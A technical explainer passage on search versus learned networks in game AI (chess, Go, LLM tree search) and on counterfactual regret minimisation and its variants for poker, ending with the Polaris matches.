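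Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training for the same gain in strength. He explains the nearly even trade-off between them by saying that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices in all of them. However, training is done once and search is repeated at every move, so heavier training uses less computation overall for a program that will play many games.

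Jones's result comes from a small game in which the best programs reached perfect play. All the networks learned from games that used a 64-position search, so Jones measured how training replaces search during play, not how to train without search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites a similar relation between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but relies on Jones for the trade-off between training and search. It is unknown whether his ratio holds in full-sized Go. If it did, replacing the 1,600 simulations that AlphaGo Zero used for each training move would take about 500 times as much training.

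### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to play chess without search. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models, in which every part of the input can influence the processing of every other part. The largest version had 270 million weights.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" used 10 million human games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion examples, which a single copy of Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days to evaluate. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program used the network to score each legal move once and chose the move with the highest score, without examining any replies. Memorising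 positions could not explain the network's success on its test puzzles, since only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in the training data.

Against people on Lichess, the network reached a blitz rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, but against other programs there its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that people resign lost positions while programs play on, or that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The player used some search in both sets of games. The network often switched between several winning plans without finishing the game, so when its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, Stockfish chose among them.

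Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament with 400 games per pair of programs. It included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

On this scale, the searchless transformer had a rating of 2,299. Stockfish had a rating of 2,711 with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, the setting that produced the transformer's training examples. At these ratings, the transformer would be expected to score about 8% against Stockfish at that setting.

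Leela's value network alone was only 52 points behind AlphaZero with search, so, as in Go, a later network without search nearly matched an earlier one with it. But adding 400 simulations to Leela still gained 440 points, almost as much as the 478 that AlphaZero's value network gained, so the better network had not made search redundant. The comparison is rough because the networks differed in size and training.

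The gap was much smaller on puzzles, where the transformer solved 95.4% of 10,000 and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%. *Stop Regressing* (2024) attributes the network's success on puzzles partly to training that gave some credit to ranges of winning chances next to the correct one, instead of treating every other range as wrong. AlphaZero was still 171 points ahead in the tournament, where a single bad move among many good ones can lose the game.

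The training examples came from an engine that uses search, so the experiment still relied on search, but before the game rather than during it. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a network trained on such examples is unlikely to become much stronger than the engine. Self-play does not have this limit, because the search keeps finding better moves for the network to imitate.

Later searchless chess models have also learned from programs that search. The model in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) learned from Stockfish 17, which the paper calls the strongest chess engine of the time and which still relies on alpha-beta search. Leela's developers instead adapted the transformer to chess in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), and according to Ruoss and colleagues, their networks beat standard transformers of similar size with less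 computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes Leela's BT4 network as playing at grandmaster level from its policy alone. The paper's match is weak evidence for that, since BT4 won five games against one player rated above 2,100, well below grandmaster level. BT4 also comes from a family of networks that learned from self-play with tree search.

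### Can a neural network do what tree search does?

These results bear on a dispute about what neural networks can compute. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether larger language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities). He argued that networks can do some kinds of computation only extremely inefficiently, and gave MCTS as his example. Engineers programmed MCTS into AlphaZero, whose network did not learn it in training.

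Byrnes accepted that a recurrent network, which feeds its output back into itself, can in principle carry out any algorithm. But he thought it would use the parallel arithmetic of a graphics chip to imitate a step-by-step computer, then use that to imitate a parallel search. He guessed this might be a million times less efficient than an engineer's program. He had low confidence in both this estimate and the essay as a whole.

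The pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed in the comments. Part of his reply concerned the name, since he denied that MuZero's search counts as MCTS. His other points do not depend on the name:

- MuZero's designers wrote that other planning methods could replace their search.
- Researchers had already built networks, such as TreeQN, that construct and evaluate a small tree within their own layers, without a millionfold slowdown.
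- Networks can play well without any search. Gwern cited Jones's exchange rate and bet that a larger MuZero network could match the full program if it had ten to a thousand times as much computation.

Gwern thinks that nearly all the playing strength comes from the network and that search only prevents an occasional blunder. Another commenter replied that the MuZero paper never tested its networks in chess or Go without search, while the AlphaGo Zero paper found its network far weaker without search. The commenter also cited Hamrick and colleagues' finding that MuZero without search lost more games than it won against an amateur-level program in 9×9 Go.

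Search added more than 2,000 Elo points in AlphaGo Zero and more than 400 in Leela, which contradicts gwern's description of it as a minor correction. His bet on more training is more plausible. It is consistent with Jones's results, and later networks without search have come close to earlier programs that used it. But in the largest direct test, by Ruoss and colleagues, the network was still 412 Elo points weaker than the search it had learned to imitate, and they could not say whether a larger network would close the gap.

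The two men were also partly discussing different things. Byrnes estimated how much computation it would take to carry out the steps of a search inside a network. Jones's and Ruoss's experiments measure whether a network can choose moves as good as those found by search. A network could do that without performing anything like MCTS, so their results do not test the millionfold figure. TreeQN is relevant to that figure, although its designers built the tree into the network by hand, so training did not have to discover it.

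After the discussion, Byrnes wrote that he should have said only that any particular learning method or network design can do some computations only extremely inefficiently. He withdrew the broader claim about neural networks because the category was too vague and his argument did not need it. In the comments he added that ordinary network code could express more algorithms than he had assumed. He left the MCTS example in the essay, which carries a 2023 note warning readers not to assume that he still agrees with most of it.

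### Positions that fool both the network and the search

Search can correct a network's mistakes only if the network evaluates the later positions more accurately than the current one. Search did little to correct a well-known weakness in Go programs. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. Ordinary amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 99% of its games when KataGo used no search, and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

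In the main attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late. Much longer searches by KataGo reduced the attacker's winning rate, but not to zero. The method is simple enough for a person to learn, and in 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, but new versions of the attack still worked.

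This fits the breadth-first experiment by Hamrick and colleagues, in which value estimates were unreliable away from the positions that normal play reaches. Looking further ahead helps once the search comes close to the capture, where the outcome is obvious. Until then, every simulation returns the same mistaken evaluation, so averaging cannot remove the error.

### Tree search over a language model's text

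Since 2023, researchers have applied the same kind of search to language models. Each node is a partly written solution, and each move adds a line of text. The language model proposes several lines with their probabilities, and a value network estimates whether the solution will end in a correct answer.

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that this method gets worse if it searches for too long. They used Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights, on school arithmetic questions from GSM8K and on Game24, where the task is to combine four numbers to make 24. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over several settings. The large budget was about 16,000 to 18,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem in GSM8K and 4,000 to 6,000 in Game24.

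| Problems | Search method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | AlphaZero's | 56.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K | modified | 55.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Game24 | AlphaZero's | 74.4 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Game24 | modified | 71.6 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

In the failed searches, the researchers found that AlphaZero's rule had put most of its visits into a few lines early and neglected better ones. Because the program then chose the most-visited line, a longer search could make an early mistake harder to undo.

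Their modification changes how the search divides its simulations at the root. It first picks a set of candidate lines, adding random noise to the model's preferences so that the choice varies. It then uses sequential halving, which splits simulations equally among the remaining candidates and repeatedly discards the worse half. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation, the best four get two more each, and the best two get four more each. This suits a program that only has to make one good final choice. In a separate test, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

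The decline on GSM8K is clear, at 3.1 points with a spread of less than one point between settings. The decline on Game24 is 1.4 points with a spread of about one, so it may be partly chance. Both results come from one small, old model, and stronger models may behave differently.

A search can also fail because its budget is too small. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested an MCTS method on 500 mathematics problems of varying difficulty. With an 8-billion-weight model, it finished no solution for 74% of the problems at 3,000 tokens per problem, and for 31% at 10,000 tokens. The search had spread its tokens over many unfinished attempts before its value estimates became useful. A competing method that merged similar attempts finished far more solutions at 3,000 tokens, but it soon ran out of new lines to explore and used only about 2,000 tokens however many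 it was allowed.

Go avoids much of this difficulty because its rules settle the result of every finished game, while a search over text often has only an unreliable estimate of whether an answer is right. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, that tree search works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and report typical gains of 10–40% there over a model that writes a single answer. Part of that gain could come from generating more text, but Ugadiarov and colleagues' Game24 results suggest that the tree itself helps. AlphaZero's search solved 74% of the problems with at most 2,000 tokens each, while writing 32 separate solutions and picking the one with the highest estimated value solved 54% with 2,500.

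## How counterfactual regret minimisation finds a strategy

In poker, the best way to play one hand depends on how the player would have played other hands, so a program cannot work out its moves one position at a time as MCTS does in Go. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) works on every information set together. It starts from random play, plays against itself many times, and after each run shifts every decision towards the actions that would have done better. The rule for these shifts comes from a simpler setting in which two players each make one choice at the same time.

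### Regret and regret matching

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round, and one of them loses by playing rock against paper. Paper would have drawn, and scissors would have won a dollar. The player's regret for an action is the payoff that action would have earned minus the payoff the player got, with the opponent's choice unchanged. Here the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors.

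Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, adds up these regrets over all past rounds and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. After this one loss, the player chooses paper one time in three, scissors two times in three and rock never. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, continue the example with a second round, in which the player picks scissors and loses to rock.

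| Round | Regrets from this round (rock, paper, scissors) | Totals so far | Next strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: rock loses to paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2: scissors loses to rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |

If no action has a positive total, the player chooses each action with equal probability. If the player always took the action with the highest total, an opponent who kept the same totals could predict every choice and win every round.

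The slot-machine problem behind UCB1 also uses the word regret, but there each machine pays out around a fixed average. Regret matching faces an opponent who may change strategy at any time, and its guarantee holds whatever the opponent does. After T rounds, the average regret per round for any action is at most

```
Δ × √A / √T
```

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs and A is the number of actions. In rock-paper-scissors Δ is 2 and A is 3, so the average regret is at most 0.035 dollars after 10,000 rounds and 0.0035 after a million.

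The proof, like CFR, uses the average payoff of the player's mixed strategy instead of the payoff of the one action drawn from it. With the table's totals of 1, 3 and 2, the strategy is 1/6, 1/2, 1/3. If the opponent now plays rock, this strategy earns 1/6 on average, so the new regrets are −1/6, 5/6 and −7/6. Multiplying each new regret by the old total for the same action and adding the results gives −1/6 + 15/6 − 14/6 = 0. The sum is always zero because the strategy's probabilities are proportional to the totals.

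As vectors, the new regrets are at right angles to the old totals. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the totals therefore grows in each round by no more than the squared length of the new regrets, which is at most A × Δ². Treating negative totals as zero can only reduce the length. After T rounds the squared length is at most T × A × Δ², so no single total exceeds Δ × √(A × T), and dividing by T gives the bound.

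### Why low regret leads to an equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced CFR, which is built on this known result.

Suppose Ann and Bob play T rounds, with average payoffs of v for Ann and −v for Bob. Let x̄ be the average of the strategies Ann used and ȳ the average of Bob's, and let u(x, y) be Ann's expected payoff when she plays x and Bob plays y. Suppose also that each player's average regret is at most ε.

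Ann's low regret means that no fixed strategy would have earned her more than v + ε per round against the strategies Bob actually used. Playing against each of Bob's strategies in turn gives the same average payoff as playing against their average, so

```
u(x, ȳ) ≤ v + ε    for every strategy x that Ann could choose
u(x̄, y) ≥ v − ε    for every strategy y that Bob could choose
```

The lower line is the same statement for Bob, who gains what Ann loses. It holds for every y, including ȳ, so u(x̄, ȳ) is at least v − ε. Ann therefore cannot gain more than 2ε by switching from x̄ while Bob plays ȳ, and the same argument applies to Bob. Game theorists call such a pair a 2ε-equilibrium.

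The argument doesn't apply to the strategies in the last round, which may be far from equilibrium. It also depends on the game being zero-sum, since the same number v appears in both lines only because Bob's gain is Ann's loss.

### Splitting a game into separate decisions

A player could in principle treat a game with several decisions as a single choice between complete plans, each of which fixes an action for every information set in advance. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. With two actions at each, a player with 6 information sets has 64 plans, and a player with 30 has more than a billion.

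Zinkevich and colleagues avoided this by giving each information set its own regrets. They needed a way to score a single decision in the middle of a game so that improving the decisions separately would improve the whole strategy. Their answer was the counterfactual value of an information set. It is the player's expected payoff from there on, multiplied by the probability that the cards and the other player's actions lead there, as if the player had tried to reach it. The calculation leaves out the player's own earlier probabilities. With π₋ᵢ for the probability contributed by everyone except player i, the formula is

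```
v(I) = Σ over positions h in I of  π₋ᵢ(h) × (expected payoff to player i from h)
```

The counterfactual regret for an action at an information set I is the counterfactual value of always taking that action at I, minus the value of the current strategy at I. CFR adds up these regrets over all iterations and applies regret matching at each information set.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. This holds because the total gain from switching to another strategy splits exactly into one part per information set. Each part is the regret for the new actions there, multiplied by the probability that the player's new strategy would lead there. This probability is at most 1, so the total gain cannot exceed the sum of the largest positive regret at each information set.

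Combining this theorem with the guarantee for regret matching gives

```
average regret for the whole game ≤ Δ × N × √A / √T
```

where N is the player's number of information sets. Halving the error in this bound takes four times as many iterations.

The bound is usually very loose. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, replaced N with a smaller number that depends on the structure of the game. They grouped a player's information sets by the actions the player had taken to get there, took the square root of each group's size and added up the results. In a one-card poker game with a 500-card deck, the player who acts first has 1,000 information sets, in two groups of 500. This replaces 1,000 with 2 × √500, or about 45, so the bound guarantees the same accuracy with about 1/500 as many iterations.

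The complete algorithm, without refinements, is:

```
set R(I, a) and S(I, a) to 0 for every information set I and action a

repeat T times:
    for every information set I:
        strategy(I) = regret matching on the totals R(I, ·)
    walk(start of the game, 1, 1, 1)

function walk(h, p1, p2, pc):
    # p1, p2, pc = what player 1, player 2 and the cards
    #              contribute to the probability of reaching h
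    if the game is over at h:
        return player 1's payoff
    if the next event at h is a deal:
        return the sum over all deals d of
               prob(d) × walk(h after d, p1, p2, pc × prob(d))

    I = the information set that contains h
    for each action a at I:
        value(a) = walk(h after a, with the acting player's own
                        probability multiplied by strategy(I, a))
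    average = sum over a of strategy(I, a) × value(a)

    for each action a at I:
        gain = value(a) − average      (times −1 if player 2 is acting)
        R(I, a) = R(I, a) + (other player's probability × pc) × gain
        S(I, a) = S(I, a) + (acting player's own probability) × strategy(I, a)
    return average

final strategy at I: S(I, a) divided by the sum of S(I, ·)
```

The average strategy in the last line gives more weight to iterations in which the player's own earlier actions were likely to lead to I. Suppose that in one iteration a player always reaches a decision and always calls there, and in another the player reaches it one time in ten and always folds. The average strategy calls 1/1.1, or 91%, of the time, rather than the 50% that equal weighting would give. Without this weighting, the average strategy would not earn the average of the payoffs from the individual iterations,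 and the equilibrium proof would fail.

### One update in Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn's three-card poker is small enough to work through by hand. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Ann acts first, and each player may add at most one more chip.

| Play | Result |
|---|---|
| Ann checks, Bob checks | higher card wins 1 |
| Ann checks, Bob bets, Ann folds | Bob wins 1 |
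| Ann checks, Bob bets, Ann calls | higher card wins 2 |
| Ann bets, Bob folds | Ann wins 1 |
| Ann bets, Bob calls | higher card wins 2 |

The game has 12 information sets, six for each player. CFR starts with both players choosing each action half the time. When Bob holds the queen and Ann has bet, she has either the jack or the king. Each of these deals has a probability of 1/6, and Ann bets half the time with either card.

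| Ann's card | Probability from the cards and Ann | Bob's payoff if he calls | Bob's payoff if he folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | +2 | −1 |
| King | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | −2 | −1 |
| Counterfactual value | | 0 | −1/6 |

Bob's current strategy calls half the time, so its value is −1/12. His regret for calling is 0 − (−1/12) = +1/12, and his regret for folding is −1/6 − (−1/12) = −1/12. Only calling has a positive total regret, so in the next iteration Bob always calls with the queen.

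This is a good reply to an opponent who bets at random, but a poor strategy in general. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) give the game's equilibria in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, and in all of them Bob calls with the queen one time in three. At that rate, Ann loses 1 chip on average with the jack whether she bluffs or checks. If she bluffs and Bob has the king, he calls and she loses 2. If he has the queen, she loses 2 one time in three and wins 1 otherwise, which averages out to 0. If Bob called more often, Ann would stop bluffing and his calls would only lose chips to her kings. If he called less often, she would bluff with every jack.

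CFR's strategies repeatedly overshoot these proportions. In the first iteration, Ann's regret for betting is +1/8 with each of the three cards, because Bob folds half the time, so in the second iteration she bets every hand. Bob now always calls with the queen or king, so she loses 2 chips each time she bets the jack and would lose only 1 by checking. Her total regrets for the jack become 3/24 for betting and 5/24 for checking, so in the third iteration she bluffs with it three times in eight. In equilibrium she bluffs with the jack anywhere from never to one time in three, and always a third as often as she bets the king.

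Over the first three iterations, Ann has bluffed with an average of 62.5% of her jacks and Bob has called with an average of 83% of his queens, both far too often. As Ann bluffs less, Bob's calls start to lose and his total for folding rises. When he folds more, her bluffs become profitable again. These swings gradually cancel out in the averages. The average strategy approaches an equilibrium, but the final one need not, which Neller and Lanctot say is the most misunderstood point about CFR. When both play equilibrium strategies, Ann loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, because Bob has the advantage of acting after her.

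Kuhn poker also shows why the counterfactual value leaves out the player's own probabilities. In the second iteration Ann bets every hand, so she never faces a bet from Bob after checking. If her own probability counted, her regrets there would be multiplied by zero, and she would learn nothing about how to respond. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same reason for this weighting, which lets regrets keep changing even at information sets that play rarely reaches.

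### Sampling part of the tree

The basic algorithm visits every position in the game tree in every iteration. Kuhn poker has a few dozen positions, but limit Texas hold'em has about 9 × 10^17. Zinkevich and colleagues therefore solved a smaller version of limit hold'em that grouped similar hands together and had 1.65 × 10^12 positions. In each iteration, they dealt one set of cards at random and updated only the information sets those cards could reach. Each iteration then visited 18,496 positions, and one processor core could run about 750 iterations a second.

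After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each position fewer than 2.5 times on average. Yet its strategy was exploitable by less than 13 thousandths of a big blind per hand within the smaller game, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. After two billion iterations, its exploitability had fallen to 2.2 thousandths. This few visits can be enough because many information sets contain a hundred or more positions, and a sample of them may show which action is better.

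Lanctot and colleagues generalised this shortcut into Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation (MCCFR), which also works in games where chance plays a small part. In each iteration the program samples some of the possible endings of the game and divides each payoff by the probability of sampling that ending. An ending that the program samples one time in a thousand counts a thousand times as much when it comes up, so on average the regrets are the same as in a full pass through the tree.

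Two ways of sampling were tested. Outcome sampling plays out a single game and updates only the decisions along it. External sampling tries all of one player's actions but samples the opponent's actions and the cards. The table gives the time for one iteration of each.

| Game | Positions (millions) | Full pass | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker, 500 cards | 22.4 | 28 s | 0.099 ms | 0.046 ms |
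| Goofspiel, a bidding card game | 98.3 | 110 s | 150 ms | 0.15 ms |
| Princess and Monster, a pursuit in the dark | 91.8 | 120 s | 28 ms | 0.085 ms |

Sampling adds noise, so it needs more iterations. For external sampling, Lanctot and colleagues proved that the increase is a constant factor however large the game is. With 95% confidence, the bound on regret is about 7.3 times higher, which corresponds to about 54 times as many iterations. In the one-card poker game, the program can do 280,000 sampled iterations in the time of one full pass, so sampling is still much faster overall. The guarantee for outcome sampling is weaker, because its bound also grows as the least likely ending becomes rarer. However, outcome sampling only requires observing the opponent's actions, not knowing their strategy, so a program could use it to learn during real play.

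Ponsen and colleagues compared MCCFR with MCTS in two-player limit hold'em. MCTS quickly found a reasonably strong strategy, but not an equilibrium. They recommend MCCFR when the quality of the final strategy matters most, because only MCCFR is proven to approach an equilibrium in poker.

### CFR+

In 2014 Oskari Tammelin, whom *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes as a hobbyist scientist, published a faster version of CFR. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, made three changes:

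- After each iteration, the program resets any negative total regret to zero.
- The players take turns to update, so that each one responds to the other's newest strategy.
- Later iterations count for more in the average strategy, with a weight that rises in proportion to the iteration number.

In the Kuhn example, Bob's total for folding the queen is −5/12 after two iterations. If Ann then stopped bluffing, basic CFR would have to raise this total above zero before Bob folded at all. CFR+ resets the negative total to zero, so Bob starts folding as soon as folding is better. Zeros are also easier to compress than a mix of large negative numbers, which saves memory.

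Linear weighting reduces the influence of the early, nearly random strategies. After 1,000 iterations, the last 500 make up 75% of the average instead of 50%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* notes that the proof behind linear weighting covers CFR+ but not basic CFR.

In one-card poker, CFR+ needed less than a tenth as many iterations as basic CFR to bring exploitability below one thousandth of a bet per hand. Tammelin also found that the latest strategy in CFR+ often comes close to an equilibrium without averaging. However, later research found games in which the latest strategies cycle while their averages converge.

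Theory did not predict this speed. According to Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, the best proven bound for CFR+ is twice as high as the one for basic CFR. Other methods have a proven error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so halving it takes only twice as many iterations, but CFR+ repeatedly did better in practice.

Researchers still cannot fully explain why taking turns helps so much. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, put the usual gain at 10 to 100 times. The common explanation is that the player who updates second sees the opponent's next strategy, which amounts to a perfect prediction. Li and Huang tested this on a family of two-action games by comparing alternating updates with a method that received the same information but used it only as a one-round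 prediction. The predictive method's strategies were 5 to 154 times more exploitable, with a median of about 29. Alternation adds the new information to the stored totals permanently, while the predictive method discards it after each round, and this changed how the strategies developed. The result rules out the simplest version of the common explanation but does not provide a new one. The games were also tiny, and the accompanying theorem depends on conditions that Li and Huang observed but did not prove.

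### Discounted and predictive versions

Resetting negative totals does not help when early iterations leave large positive totals. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a choice between three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first iteration the program chooses each action a third of the time and so loses about 333,333 on average. The actions worth 0 and 1 then have regrets of 333,333 and 333,334, so the program chooses them almost equally often. The total for the worse one falls by at most one point per iteration, so CFR+ takes 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action.

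Brown and Sandholm's linear CFR weights the regrets from iteration t by t, and in this example it settles on the best action after 970 iterations. The first 970 weights add up to about 471,000, so later iterations outweigh the initial mistake much sooner. The example is artificial, but in many games some actions are very bad mistakes, and CFR+ does relatively poorly in those games.

Discounted CFR (DCFR), the version that did best overall, treats positive and negative totals differently. After iteration t, it multiplies positive totals by t^1.5 / (t^1.5 + 1), which is 0.97 at the tenth iteration and 0.999 at the hundredth, and halves negative totals. It also weights the strategy from iteration t by t² in the average. DCFR converged faster than CFR+ in every game that Brown and Sandholm tested, including parts of no-limit hold'em. But the totals of bad actions no longer become strongly negative,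 so the program has fewer chances to save time by skipping them.

Predictive CFR+ estimates the next iteration's regrets, usually by assuming they will repeat the latest ones. After the two rounds of rock-paper-scissors above, the totals are 1, 3 and 2 and the latest regrets are 1, 2 and 0. The algorithm chooses its next strategy as if the totals were already 2, 5 and 2, so it plays rock 2/9 of the time, paper 5/9 and scissors 2/9. It then discards the estimate and stores the regrets that actually occur.

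In *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) tested this version on 18 benchmark games. It converged faster than earlier versions in every game except two poker games, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. DCFR remained the fastest in poker, except in games with few betting rounds. Poker had been the standard test for these algorithms, so these results are a reason not to judge them on poker alone. Farina and colleagues also showed that regret matching and its CFR+ variant are special cases of two standard optimisation methods. Those methods need a step size, which controls how far each update goes, but here it cancels out, which is why CFR works without tuning.

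The gap between theory and practice has since narrowed. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) introduces a form of regret matching whose total regret stays below a constant when two copies play each other, so average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/T. For CFR in games with several decisions, however, the result covers only games with an equilibrium that plays every action with positive probability. Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, since Bob should never fold the king.

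The newest versions come from automated search. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) started from CFR+ and used AlphaEvolve, which also wrote new rules for MCTS, to rewrite its update rules on four small games. They then compared the result, VAD-CFR, with seven existing versions on 18 games, including the four training games. After 1,000 iterations, VAD-CFR was the least exploitable on 15 games and in the top three on all 18.

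Most of the program's complexity was unnecessary for the 14 unseen games. When the researchers removed one part at a time, three mattered most on those games: a prediction of the next regrets, very fast discounting of negative totals, and a rule that leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average. A simpler version with only these parts was typically about 24% less exploitable than VAD-CFR on the unseen games, but about six times more exploitable on the training games. The 500-iteration rule suits a test that stops after 1,000 iterations, and there is no reason to expect the same number to be best for a longer run. All 18 games were also small enough to search in full, so the results do not show how the new versions behave in full-sized poker.

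### Where the guarantees stop

The equilibrium guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games. In other games, CFR still keeps each player's regret low, but the players' average strategies need not form an equilibrium. A standard example from game theory, which Neller and Lanctot use for another purpose, illustrates this. Monica and Gary are choosing between a film and a football match. If they both choose the film, Monica gets 2 and Gary gets 1. If they both choose football, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

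Suppose that over many rounds they go to the film together half the time and to football together half the time. Each earns 1.5 on average, and neither would have done better by always choosing the film or always choosing football, so neither has any regret. Each player's average strategy is to choose each option half the time. But if they follow these strategies independently, they meet only half the time and earn 0.75 each, and Monica could earn 1 by always choosing the film. The low regret depended on their choices matching in each round, and averaging each player's strategy separately does not preserve that match. In such games, CFR approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Some of the games in the AlphaEvolve study have three or four players, so the theorem does not guarantee good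 results there, and the evidence for them is experimental.

The guarantee also assumes that players never forget what they have seen or done. Programs for large games sometimes drop old information to save memory. Lanctot (2013), in *Monte Carlo Sampling and Regret Minimization for Equilibrium Computation and Decision-Making*, extends the guarantee to some games with forgetting, but also gives a small zero-sum game of this kind in which CFR fails to reduce average regret.

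Memory is the main practical limit. CFR stores two numbers for each action at each information set, the total regret and the total for the average strategy. The older method for finding equilibria, linear programming, needed far more memory. It finds the best values for a set of variables under fixed constraints, and may need an entry for every pairing of one player's actions with the other's. If each player has a million combinations of information set and action, CFR stores four million numbers, while the linear program may need a trillion.

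Even so, the memory CFR needs grows with the number of information sets. Limit hold'em has 3.2 × 10^14 information sets with up to three actions at each, so basic CFR would have to store up to 2 × 10^15 numbers. The smaller version that Zinkevich and colleagues solved had 5.7 × 10^7 information sets and needed fewer than 350 million numbers. Computing time grows as well. In their experiments with four sizes of game, the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy rose in proportion to the number of information sets.

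When a program solves a smaller game in place of the full one, as it must in no-limit hold'em, the theorem applies only to the smaller game. Zinkevich and colleagues reported an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a big blind, but that figure covers only opponents who group hands the same way the program does. An opponent who distinguishes hands that the program treats as identical can win more, and in 2007 nobody could calculate how much more in the full game.

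## The poker programs built on counterfactual regret minimisation

Full-sized poker has too many information sets for basic CFR to store, so researchers first ran the algorithm on smaller games. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, describes the usual procedure, in which a team designs a smaller game that resembles the real one (abstraction), runs CFR on it (solving), and converts the resulting strategy back to the real game during play (translation). Groups at the University of Alberta and Carnegie Mellon University built many of the leading programs this way.

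### Shrinking the game

Card abstraction sorts similar hands into groups, called buckets, and gives every hand in a bucket the same strategy. A king-high flush and a queen-high flush might share a bucket. Before any shared cards appear, the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards can be grouped into 169 buckets without losing any information, because the suits are interchangeable. Later rounds have far more combinations, and grouping them discards real differences between hands. Brown and Sandholm warn in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that at the highest level even the difference between those two flushes can decide who wins.

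No-limit poker also needs action abstraction, which shrinks the game by keeping only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot, the whole pot and all of a player's chips. The opponent can still bet any amount. If the smaller game contains bets of 100 and 200 and the opponent bets 150, the program must treat the bet as one of the two. This step is called translation, and it gives opponents a reason to choose bet sizes that the smaller game leaves out.

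A finer abstraction usually produces a stronger strategy, but no theorem guarantees it. Johanson notes that researchers have found abstraction pathologies, in which a strictly finer abstraction produces a strategy that loses more in the real game.

### Polaris, 2007 and 2008

The University of Alberta's program Polaris played limit hold'em against professionals twice. In July 2007 it faced Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in four matches, using a duplicate format to reduce the effect of luck. The two men played separate copies of Polaris with the same cards but in opposite seats, so when Laak had strong cards, the copy playing Eslami had them too. Each man played 500 hands per match, and a side had to finish 25 big blinds ahead to win. Polaris won one match, drew one and lost two.

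A year later an improved version played six matches against a team of limit hold'em specialists. It won three, drew one and lost two, becoming the first program to beat professional poker players in a meaningful competition.

Neither result was statistically significant. Johanson puts the standard deviation of a single hand between strong players at about 5,000 mbb/g, and the duplicate format lowers it to about 1,800. Over the 2,000 duplicate hands of 2007, the standard error was still about 40 mbb/g. Professionals commonly aim to win 50 mbb/g from a weaker player, so even an advantage of that size could easily have gone undetected.

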